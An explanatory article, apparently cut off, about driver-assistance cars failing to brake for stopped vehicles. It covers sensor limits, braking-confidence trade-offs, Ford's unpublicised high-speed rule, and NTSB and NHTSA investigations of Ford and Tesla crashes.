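# Driver-Assistance Crashes with Stationary Vehicles: What the Investigations Show and What They Teach about AI Deployment

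## How driver assistance works and who investigates its crashes

Many new cars can hold a set speed, keep their distance from the vehicle ahead and stay in the middle of the lane while the driver watches the road. Engineers call this combination partial automation, or Level 2. Cars in this mode have repeatedly driven at high speed into vehicles stopped in their lane, including fire trucks, police cars and broken-down cars. Typically, neither the driver nor the car brakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented two fatal examples in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both cars were Fords travelling at more than 70 mph, and their records show no braking or steering by the driver or any system before impact.

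Each of those cars had three defences against such a collision: cruise control that slows for traffic, automatic emergency braking, and a driver. To work out what failed in a given crash, we need to know what each defence could do.

### Levels and functions

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). US regulators have adopted this scheme. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, and the driver does everything else, including watching for hazards. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is running. The level depends on which feature is running at the time, so one car can move between levels during a trip.

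For these crashes, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Below Level 3 a human is the driver, however little that person is doing. SAE's public chart, printed in SAE Update (2022), labels Levels 0 to 2 "You are driving", even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and the driver is not steering. The levels describe roles in the design, which people may neglect. Someone who stops watching the road under cruise control "still has the role of driver", according to SAE International. The NTSB points out that a Level 2 system needs only "limited" detection and response, so there are events it cannot recognise or react to. A Level 2 car may therefore fail to slow for a stopped vehicle and still be performing within its definition.

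Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver has set, slows when the car approaches a slower vehicle, and accelerates again once the path clears. Lane centring steers the car to keep it in its lane. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot each combine these two functions, and BlueCruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways.

Two further functions, forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB), deal with emergencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, defines both in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule that most new light vehicles must meet by September 2029. FCW uses the distance to an object and the speed at which the gap is closing to detect when a collision may be imminent. It then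 alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration, but does not brake. AEB applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too weakly.

AEB is separate from the system that steers a car along a highway. SAE leaves it out of the levels of automation because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over any part of driving on a sustained basis. On the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both of the NTSB's cases, the driver can switch AEB off after starting the car and still engage BlueCruise. AEB comes back on at the next start, and the driver cannot switch off FCW at all. Ford's owner's manual also warns that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system". A car may therefore fail to slow under ACC and still brake under AEB, or the reverse, so an account of a crash has to treat the two separately.

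The last function, the driver monitoring system (DMS), estimates whether the driver is attentive by measuring the force of hands on the steering wheel or by using a camera aimed at the face. Ford's hands-free mode uses a camera on the steering column and counts only a gaze through the windshield as attentive. The driver gets a first alert after looking elsewhere for five continuous seconds. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts escalate to continuous sound and vibration, and the car eventually brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. The NTSB notes that Ford designed this system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or alcohol impairment.

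### Sensors and software

Most of these functions depend on radar, cameras, or both. Radar sends out radio waves and derives an object's distance, angle and speed from the echo. It measures speed by the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency that relative motion produces. Automotive radars reach 250 metres or more and are less affected than cameras by darkness and bad weather, according to *CLOCs-R* (2026), a paper on long-range detection. But they are poor at detecting shapes. Conventional units have coarse angular resolution and return sparse points with no height information, as *Doracamom* (2025) explains. Without height, it is hard to tell a car in the lane from a sign or bridge above it. Doppler readings make detection considerably more accurate. *CLOCs-R* cites a research dataset from Delft on which a radar detector's accuracy score fell from 38.0 to 29.1 without them.

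Cameras have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. According to *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, they capture the fine detail needed to recognise objects but perform worse in poor visibility. *CaR1* (2025) calls estimating depth from one camera "an ill-posed problem". A small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image, so software has to infer the distance from other cues.

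Sensor fusion combines camera and radar data into one estimate of what lies ahead, and the way it does so affects what the car can miss. In CenterFusion, a well-known research method, a neural network first finds the centres of objects in the camera image. The software then uses radar echoes from the wedge of space behind each centre to correct the object's distance and speed. *CLOCs-R* reports that this cut speed errors sharply but hardly improved the detection rate, since radar "can only refine objects the camera has already found". If the camera network overlooks a stopped car, such a design will miss it even if the radar picks it up. Other methods place radar and camera data on a shared overhead map before detecting anything, which lets radar contribute earlier, though some of them then rely heavily on the camera's depth estimates.

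The Ford Mustang Mach-E has one mid-range radar, four short-range radars and a forward camera. Its automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses fused sensor data and requires high confidence in that data, while its forward collision warning (FCW) can respond to a moving object using radar alone.

Some of this software is learned, and some consists of rules that engineers wrote. To recognise vehicles in images, developers typically train a neural network on many labelled examples rather than writing out what a fire truck looks like. Many fusion methods are learned too. Engineers usually hand-set values such as the following distance in ACC, the confidence that AEB requires and the five-second timer in Ford's driver monitor, though these may be applied to a learned component's output. The distinction matters for diagnosis because more or better training data might help a network that fails to recognise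 a vehicle, but would not change a rule that discards a vehicle the sensors have detected.

Carmakers only partly disclose this division. Ford told the NTSB that above 65 mph its adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving, but the owner's manual does not mention this. A driver or a police officer at the scene would have no way to tell whether the system had followed this rule or failed to recognize the vehicle.

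### How much time there is

At 75 mph, a car covers 110 feet per second (75 × 5,280 ÷ 3,600). It would therefore take about 12 seconds to reach a stopped vehicle visible from 1,300 feet, the sight distance at one of the Ford crashes.

Stopping takes much less than that. In one example, the NTSB assumes braking at 1 g, which a car like the Mach-E can typically manage on a dry, level road, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. The stopping distance is then 0.2*v* + *v*²/2*g*, where *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. From 62 mph this is 146 feet, the NTSB's figure. From 75 mph it is about 210 feet, so full braking can begin as late as 1.9 seconds before the car would hit. From 45 mph it is only about 80 feet, because the larger term grows with the square of the speed.

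The margin between twelve seconds and two shrinks quickly. A driver who looks away for the five seconds that Ford's monitor permits before its first alert travels 550 feet. Radar with a range of 250 metres (820 feet) covers seven and a half seconds of travel. Gentler braking, as one would want from cruise control, has to start earlier. At a third of the force, the car needs nearly 590 feet to stop, so the system must confidently detect the stationary vehicle at that distance. The worst case is a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped one at short range. If that happens two seconds before impact, the car has 220 feet left, ten more than the hardest braking requires, and a human driver would spend most of the two seconds reacting.

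### The two agencies

The NTSB is independent of the Department of Transportation. Its five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause of an accident and on recommendations to prevent others (NTSB, 2024). Before the vote, staff collect evidence at the scene and from records and interviews, reconstruct the sequence of events and draft a report. Companies can take part in the investigation as formal parties. According to *The Investigative Process*, the NTSB usually aims to finish an investigation in 12 to 24 months and handles about 60 accidents a year outside aviation, across road, rail, sea and pipelines. By comparison, US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019. NTSB reports are the most detailed evidence on individual crashes, but they cannot be used to estimate how often such crashes happen.

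The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot require them. It addresses its recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and others, then publicly classifies their responses. In 2022, for instance, it asked NHTSA to require all new vehicles to have technology that detects a drunk driver and limits the car's operation. In November 2023 it classified NHTSA's reply as "Open—Unacceptable Response", and it repeated the recommendation in its 2026 report.

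NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, sets binding standards for new vehicles and oversees recalls. US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days once it knows, or should know, of a safety defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash or of injury in a crash. Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 966 recalls in 2019, compared with 88 formal investigations. NHTSA's staff screen complaints, manufacturers' data and other reports, and rank each possible defect by severity and frequency on a grid. For faults that can kill and give the driver no warning, the generic version of the grid is red from the second-lowest of five frequency levels upward. A failure to slow the car, with no alert to the driver, would seem to fall into that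 category.

A formal investigation then moves through stages. The table lists these stages, the target times from NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, and the course of one real case, which NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises.

| Stage | What happens | Target | Tesla Autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA requests technical data, complaints and claims from the maker | 8 months | From 2021 |
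| Engineering analysis | NHTSA adds tests, inspections and questions to other makers | 18 months | June 2022 to April 2024 |
| Recall | The maker files a defect report and offers owners a free remedy | – | December 2023 |
| Recall query | NHTSA examines whether the remedy is adequate | 8 months | From April 2024 |

If the evidence points to a defect and the maker has not acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall. It can then formally find a defect and order a recall, and the Department of Justice can go to court to enforce the order. Investigations ordinarily end sooner, when the maker files a recall at the agency's urging, which NHTSA calls an "influenced recall". The agency therefore often never has to prove its case in a formal decision.

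### Rare on one drive, foreseeable across a fleet

On any one drive, a driver is unlikely to meet a vehicle stopped in a fast lane. The NTSB observes that drivers in sparse night-time traffic do not expect one, and that expectation affects what people notice. It cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which participants watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones.

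A manufacturer has to plan for every drive its customers make. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver meets a stopped vehicle at highway speed once in 100,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one every ten years, and two million such drivers would together meet 200,000 a year. The exposure is also growing. Among 2023 models from makers that account for 80% of the US passenger fleet (Tesla was not in the study), 54% had lane centring. The stopped vehicle is a familiar test case, and for about a decade it has been one of the three standard rear-end scenarios in the main US and European test programmes.

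NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot covered 2,031,220 cars. Among crashes reported up to August 2023, the agency identified 211 in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or lessen the collision. Such crashes were rare, at about one for every 9,600 cars, but NHTSA still described the driver behaviour behind them as "foreseeable misuse". The ratio is rough because the 211 crashes include collisions with obstacles other than stopped vehicles and leave out crashes for which NHTSA had too little data to judge.

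## Why a car may not brake for a stopped vehicle

A car brakes for a stopped vehicle only if a sensor registers the vehicle, a detector recognises it, the combined sensor data reach a certain confidence, no written rule suppresses the response, and enough road remains. If any of these conditions fails, the car drives on, but the remedies differ. More training data would help with only some of the failures.

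### Radar and objects that do not move

Suppose a car is travelling at 75 mph behind a truck doing 60. The car's radar measures the truck approaching at 15 mph. Fixed objects straight ahead, such as road signs and overhead bridges, approach at 75 mph, so the software can easily pick out the truck by its speed. A stopped car also approaches at 75 mph, so its speed doesn't distinguish it from the signs and bridges.

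*RadarTrack* (2025), a paper on measuring a car's own speed by radar, gives the speed at which every stationary object approaches as *v* cos *θ*, where *v* is the car's speed and *θ* is the angle between the direction of travel and the object. Dividing an echo's measured speed by cos *θ* therefore gives the car's own speed if the object is stationary, and some other value if it is moving. This separates moving objects from stationary ones very well, but it groups a broken-down car with every guardrail and signpost, and speed cannot distinguish between them.

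Radar would have to use position to tell a stopped vehicle from a bridge or guardrail. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) explains that radar is poor at judging height, partly because it covers only a narrow vertical angle. The problem is familiar enough that an international safety standard, ISO/PAS 21448, includes a metal bridge in its test plan. Guardrails also return many echoes, which software can mistake for stationary vehicles. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, required a clear area three metres to each side of the car and 30 metres ahead in its automatic emergency braking (AEB) tests, but real roads do not provide that clearance. Software can use the guardrail echoes to trace the edges of the road and ignore everything outside them, though that would not help with a bridge overhead.

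Some radar echoes do not correspond to a real object. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (Kopp, Kellner and colleagues, 2021) traces these false echoes to signals that bounce off the underside of a vehicle, travel back and forth between two vehicles, or reflect off a guardrail or concrete wall. False echoes that recur in the same place over several measurements are especially troublesome, because recurrence would otherwise be a good sign that an object is real. The paper's filter found most of the false echoes, but it also removed a small share of echoes from real objects.

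So the radar has often registered a stopped vehicle, but only in the sense that it received an echo. Sensors can also fail to register a vehicle at all because it is out of range, hidden behind another one, or too dark for the camera. Ford's manual warns of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights".

### What a camera network has learned to recognise

The camera could show whether an echo comes from a car or a bridge, provided that its detector recognises the car. Developers usually train detectors to find objects from a fixed list of classes, as *Detecting What Matters* (2025) explains, and this training does not prepare them for objects outside the list. Fire trucks may well be on the list, but one parked diagonally across two lanes at night with its doors open looks unlike almost every example in the training set.

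Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all the examples, so it does little to correct errors on rare ones. If one vehicle image in 10,000 showed a car standing sideways, missing every such car would raise the network's overall miss rate by only 0.01 percentage points, and the fault would be hard to detect from an overall accuracy score.

Unusual vehicles are rare in the research data. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 widely used driving datasets and sorted the objects into 14 categories. Industrial, irregularly shaped and specialised vehicles were all among the five rarest, with specialised vehicles second rarest after animals. Carmakers' private collections are far larger and may have a different mix. Researchers also treat stopped vehicles as unusual events. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of rare driving situations, includes both "stationary vehicle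 obstruction" and emergency vehicles among its scenario types. It includes a clip only if the unusual element clearly changes what the car does, so a fire truck standing harmlessly on the shoulder would not qualify.

*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) cautions that collecting more footage may not help unless the footage is also more varied. Researchers have therefore begun to look for rare objects deliberately. *SearchAD* (2026) labelled them by hand in unfiltered recordings, so the dataset keeps their natural frequency. Other researchers generate synthetic examples. *M4World* (2026) used a few real clips of trucks hauling trees to adapt a driving simulator, and added synthetic clips of these trucks to a detector's training data. The detector then found more of them and did about as well as before on ordinary scenes. This result is encouraging, but it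 covers only one kind of object, and developers had to know that the object was a problem before they could fix it.

Another approach, occupancy prediction, divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates which of them are filled. This suits the stopped-vehicle problem because knowing that something solid is in the lane matters much more than knowing what it is. In practice, these networks usually label the cubes as well, and they still handle unfamiliar objects poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports a score (AuROC) of 65.5% for its method of flagging unknown objects. This means the method would rank a cube from an unknown object as stranger than one from a familiar scene about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. *ProOOD* (2026) attributes poor results of this kind to overconfidence, which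 can persist in a network that is highly accurate on familiar scenes.

These scores measure whether the software flags an object as unknown. A network could fail to flag an object and still mark its space as occupied, so the 65.5% score doesn't measure the share of obstacles a car would notice.

### How much confidence braking requires

In the Philadelphia crash, one of the two Ford cases, the software detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact but did not request braking, because the detection did not reach the high confidence that Ford's AEB requires. The NTSB thinks this detection probably came from radar alone. It adds that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when only the radar detects it.

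Requiring two sensors to agree is an easy way to remove false alarms, but it also means missing more real obstacles. Suppose, again for illustration, that radar and camera each mistake 1% of harmless objects for obstacles, and that their errors are independent. Both will make this mistake on only one in 10,000 harmless objects. But if radar detects 95% of real obstacles and the camera 90%, both will detect only 85.5% of them. If darkness cuts the camera's detection rate to 50%, that figure falls to 47.5%, and even a perfect radar would raise it only to 50%.

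Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of radar-camera AEB to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night, with other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. The owner's manual has no specific warning about stationary vehicles. It gives the car's maximum speed as the upper limit for detecting both moving and stationary vehicles, and lists darkness among the conditions that can reduce performance.

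### Why the threshold is high

Makers demand this much confidence because real obstacles are rare and a car passes many things that resemble them. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose as before that a driver meets a stopped vehicle at highway speed once in 100,000 miles, and that the car also passes ten harmless objects per mile that its software has to judge, such as signs, bridges, barriers and shadows. Over 100,000 miles, the software would have to judge a million harmless objects and one real obstacle.

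Software that correctly judges 99.9% of both harmless objects and real obstacles will almost certainly brake for the stopped vehicle. It will also brake for 0.1% of the million harmless objects, or 1,000 times, so only about one in a thousand braking events will have a real cause. If someone drives 10,000 miles a year, the car would brake needlessly about 100 times a year, or twice a week, and the driver would probably switch the system off.

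In general, the share of brakings that have a real cause is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the proportion of objects that are real obstacles, *s* is the proportion of real obstacles that trigger braking, and *f* is the proportion of harmless objects that do. With *p* at one in a million, *f* also has to fall to about one in a million before even half the brakings are justified.

Engineers can reduce braking for harmless objects by raising the threshold for braking, but the car will then miss more real obstacles. Suppose the software gives every object a score and brakes when the score exceeds the threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmless objects and real vehicles follow bell curves of the same width, just far enough apart that one threshold classifies 99.9% of each group correctly. The table shows the effect of raising that threshold. Its last column assumes that darkness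 lowers the scores of real vehicles by one standard deviation.

| Harmless objects that trigger braking | False brakings per 100,000 miles | Stopped vehicles missed, good light | Stopped vehicles missed, darkness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2.8% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 7.7% | 33% |

At the strictest setting, a typical driver's car brakes falsely once in ten years, and few people would complain about that. But two million such drivers would encounter 200,000 stopped vehicles a year, and their cars would miss about 15,000 of them in good light. They would miss about 67,000 if every encounter were in the dark.

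Real software is less crude than this. It reassesses an object as the car approaches and can wait for more evidence, though waiting leaves less distance to stop. Better sensors and training also move the two curves apart, reducing both kinds of error. NHTSA evidently expects carmakers to achieve this, since its standard for 2029 will require AEB to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness.

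### Ford's 65 mph rule

Adaptive cruise control could in principle slow the car gently, long before an emergency. But when the car is travelling above 65 mph, Ford's unpublicised rule stops the system from slowing for any vehicle that the sensors have detected but never registered as moving.

Ford gave the NTSB two reasons why its system may not brake for a stopped vehicle: the software might mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stationary vehicle, and sudden braking without cause could endanger the traffic around the car. The risk of a mistake grows with speed because the car has to react from further away, where Ford sees "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". Some geometry supports this, since gentle braking from 75 mph has to begin nearly 590 feet away, where a 12-foot lane is only about 1.2 degrees wide. An error of one degree at that distance shifts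 an object's measured position sideways by about ten feet, enough to place a roadside sign in the lane. Ford also said it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which opened the second stage of an investigation into 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es, describes the same rule but puts the threshold at 62 mph (100 km/h). The difference does not matter for the two fatal crashes, since both cars were travelling faster than 70 mph. Below the threshold, ACC may slow for a stationary vehicle, but only if the sensor data provide strong enough evidence of one.

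The condition "never interpreted as moving" makes the rule hard for a driver to discover. When traffic ahead brakes to a halt, the sensors have already tracked those cars in motion, so the rule does not apply and ACC can slow down behind them. ACC does not respond this way to a car that broke down ten minutes earlier, because the sensors never tracked it in motion, but the driver sees a stopped car in both cases. The NTSB observes that drivers revise their understanding of what a system can do as they use it, and someone whose car has slowed for many queues has good reason to expect it to slow for a broken-down car.

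Owners' complaints fit this account. NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports about Ford and Lincoln vehicles with partial automation and found a pattern of allegations that ACC had failed to respond to a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. Drivers often described this as unexpected, and either the driver had to brake hard or the car had to make an emergency intervention to avoid a collision. The rule cannot explain all of these reports, because it does not cover slow-moving vehicles.

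Ford permits hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph on a dark highway, it had designed adaptive cruise control not to respond to a stationary vehicle and did not expect automatic emergency braking to respond either, so avoiding a crash depended on the driver alone.

The base-rate problem makes some rule of this kind defensible, but it is harder to defend leaving the rule out of the manual or allowing hands-free driving at speeds where the rule applies. The NTSB has asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines under which manufacturers would set a system's maximum speed according to what the whole system can handle. For Ford, that could mean a lower top speed for hands-free driving until the sensors improve.

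### When too little time is left

Even a system with none of these faults may not have enough time to stop in a cut-out. If the stopped vehicle comes into view three seconds before impact at 75 mph, the software has about 1.1 seconds to detect it, recognise it and reach the confidence level required to brake before full braking has to begin. If the vehicle comes into view two seconds before impact, the software has about a tenth of a second.

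Braking late still makes a crash less severe. If the software takes half a second in the two-second case, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to reach full force, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 37 mph instead of 75, with about a quarter of the kinetic energy.

Ford's rule also applies in a cut-out. The vehicle in front has hidden the stopped one, so the sensors have never tracked the stopped vehicle moving, and above 65 mph ACC will not slow for it. If the car had been following at less than its set speed, ACC could even accelerate towards the stopped vehicle.

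A crash can follow another driver's swerve without being a cut-out. In San Antonio, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped car, but that driver estimated that the crash came 5 to 15 seconds later. Because the Ford driver had a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, the NTSB concluded that the crash was not a cut-out. The NTSB could not determine whether the Philadelphia crash was one, because the car's automation module had recorded only two seconds of data before the impact.

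### Braking for nothing

Tesla drivers have reported the kind of false braking that worries Ford. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE22002) into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers had complained that the cars slowed suddenly on clear roads while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance system) was running. By the end of the investigation, the agency had about 25,900 reports, including those made to Tesla.

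NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on June 29, 2026, describes a typical event in which a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The driver usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lane, and NHTSA identified no collisions. AEB was not involved. Some of the data came from after Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, so radar clutter cannot be the whole explanation for false braking.

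NHTSA closed the case because it saw a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The gap between the cars and the vehicles behind them had not shrunk enough to cause a collision, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. NHTSA also said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

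Arithmetic supports the reasoning about distance. If a car slows by 15 mph over two seconds, the gap behind it shrinks by 22 feet. A driver following two seconds behind at 75 mph starts with a gap of 220 feet and, without braking, would take another nine seconds to reach the car. A driver following half a second behind would reach it in another 1.5 seconds.

This is decent evidence that brief slowing, which an alert driver can override, rarely causes harm. It weakens Ford's case against letting ACC react at all at high speed, but it is little guide to the harm from a false emergency stop, when the car would brake much harder. The fall in complaints is weaker evidence that Tesla solved the problem, because complaints had risen and fallen with news coverage and a recall, and NHTSA published no figures on whether the updated cars missed more real obstacles.

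A car that stops completely in a fast lane is dangerous because other vehicles then have to avoid it. Two reports from August 2026 raise the possibility that Teslas using driver assistance have done this. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026), published by the news site Electrek, matches a crash in Florida on October 6, 2025, to one of Tesla's filings with NHTSA. A truck had struck a 2020 Model 3 standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4, and the state police did not know why the car was there. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) makes a similar match for a crash in Mesa, Arizona, on October 31, in which a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 from behind. Both Tesla drivers died.

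In both filings, Tesla gives the car's speed as 0 mph and marks driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The reporting order covers systems engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so this entry does not establish that the system stopped the car. The car could have stopped because of false braking, a mechanical fault, a driver who fell ill, or a safety feature that activates when the driver no longer responds. Electrek itself matched the crashes to the filings.

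Neither crash contradicts NHTSA's finding of no collisions in PE22002, since both cars were 2020 models and the investigation covered cars starting with model year 2021. A complete stop would also be a different fault from the brief slowing in those complaints. Tesla has told NHTSA that it holds data from both cars' event recorders, which might show what stopped them. But Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the company redacted the crash narrative and the software version from both filings as confidential business information.

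## Crash inquiries into Tesla's Autopilot, by investigators and in court

Five crashes of Teslas running on Autopilot between 2016 and 2019 led to detailed inquiries. The NTSB investigated four of them, in Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, and in Culver City and Mountain View, California. The fifth, in Key Largo, Florida, went before a federal jury in Miami in 2025. Only the Culver City and Key Largo cars hit a parked vehicle, and neither braked. The Culver City car detected a fire truck far too late, while the Key Largo car detected a parked SUV but did not respond.

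All five cars are now old. The one in Culver City was a 2014 Model S with Tesla's first Autopilot hardware: a forward camera, a radar and ultrasonic sensors. According to the NTSB's report on that crash, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), Tesla introduced version 2.0 in October 2016 and began producing version 3 in early 2019, with different sensors and detection capabilities. In mid-2021 Tesla switched to cameras alone. It has also shortened the time drivers may keep their hands off the wheel in slow traffic, introduced seven-day suspensions for misuse, and recalled its cars in December 2023 over Autopilot's driver controls. The findings about how the older cars detected obstacles are therefore a poor guide to how a new Tesla does. The findings about drivers are probably less dated, because people have changed less than the hardware.

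### Culver City: a fire truck behind a lane change

On the morning of January 22, 2018, a fire truck stood diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City with its emergency lights flashing. Its crew had responded to a crash on the other side of the freeway. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a large SUV or pickup in that lane. The vehicle ahead moved right to go around the fire truck, and the Tesla stayed in the lane, sped up and hit the fire truck. No one was in the fire truck, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

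The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from data that Tesla had downloaded from the car.

| Time before impact | What the car's data show |
| --- | --- |
| 7 to 4 seconds | The Tesla holds 21 mph while the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks from 148 to 108 feet |
| 4 to 3 seconds | The vehicle ahead changes lanes |
| 3 to 0 seconds | The Tesla accelerates towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 seconds | The system detects a stationary object and warns the driver with a light and a sound |
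| Impact | The Tesla is doing 30.9 mph, and neither the driver nor automatic emergency braking (AEB) has braked |

This cut-out left the Tesla plenty of road to stop, though one at highway speed can leave too little. The Tesla travelled roughly 115 to 145 feet between the lane change and the collision with the truck. A car braking fully from 21 mph needs only about 21 feet, including the fifth of a second the brakes take to reach full force, and a driver who took a second and a half to react could still have stopped in under 70. By the time the system detected the truck, about 22 feet remained. Even if it had braked immediately, the car would still have hit the truck at about 23 mph.

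The car therefore had enough road to brake, and the failure came earlier, in sensing the truck, recognising it or reaching sufficient confidence to brake. The evidence does not show which. Tesla told the NTSB that its automatic emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. The camera's detector may well have failed to recognise a fire truck parked at an angle, which is an unusual shape. The software may also have discarded the radar echo as background. Investigators had no camera data, which might have settled the question.

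There is no sign of a speed rule like Ford's. The owner's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. This crash fit that description, except that the car was traveling well below 50 mph in the final seconds.

Two other written rules did contribute to the crash, and both worked as designed. The first made the cruise control speed up once it no longer detected a vehicle ahead. The driver had set it to 80 mph in a 65 mph zone, although he remembered setting 65. Accelerating from 21 mph more than doubled the car's kinetic energy by the time it hit the truck.

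The second rule governed how long the driver could go without holding the steering wheel. Autopilot ran for 29 minutes of the 66-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of that time. In the last 13 minutes 48 seconds, it displayed four visual prompts to hold the wheel and sounded one audible warning. It detected no hands on the wheel for the final 3 minutes 41 seconds. This version of the software waited two or three minutes before prompting the driver at highway speeds, but ten minutes in slow traffic, between 8 and 25 mph. By 2019 Tesla had cut the ten-minute wait to two minutes.

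The sensor measured force on the wheel, so the 78 seconds may understate how often the driver touched it. He said he kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. He also said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and that he never saw the fire truck. He told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but not other uses.

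The driver told investigators that the name "Autopilot" was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. But he found the system reliable and had not read the manual. He liked using Autopilot most in carpool lanes because cars there do not usually change lanes.

The NTSB's probable cause had three parts: the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on Autopilot; an Autopilot design that "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task"; and the driver's use of the system contrary to Tesla's guidance. The NTSB did not include the car's failure to brake for the truck. This omission fits the driver's role at Level 2, but someone who reads only the probable cause would not learn about the detection problem. The report made no new recommendations.

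### Mountain View: steering into a barrier

Two months later, Autopilot steered a 2017 Model X out of its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View. The car entered the gore, the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete median barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the gore "due to system limitations" and the driver failing to respond because he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. The NTSB also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash.

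The probable cause for this crash lists the automation first, perhaps because it did something wrong, whereas the Culver City car failed to do something that Level 2 does not require. The finding concerns steering, so it does not identify which of the five conditions for braking failed. Barriers are difficult for radar software because fixed structures beside the road are the objects it most often has to ignore. This general difficulty does not explain why this car reached the barrier at 71 mph.

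The inquiry also found a safety failure unrelated to automation. An earlier crash had wrecked the attenuator, an energy-absorbing cushion meant to protect the end of the barrier. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state transportation department was slow to make repairs of this kind. The NTSB found that the driver would probably have survived with a working attenuator, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper.

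In February 2020 the NTSB made nine recommendations and warned that federal oversight of partial automation was insufficient (CollisionWeek, *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems*, 2020). It addressed them to NHTSA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, SAE International, phone makers and Apple. In the first, it asked NHTSA to expand the agency's consumer test programme for forward collision avoidance, according to NHTSA's reply (2020). Tesla was not a recipient, though the NTSB had already written to the company about driver monitoring in 2017.

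### Crossing trucks and the 2017 recommendations

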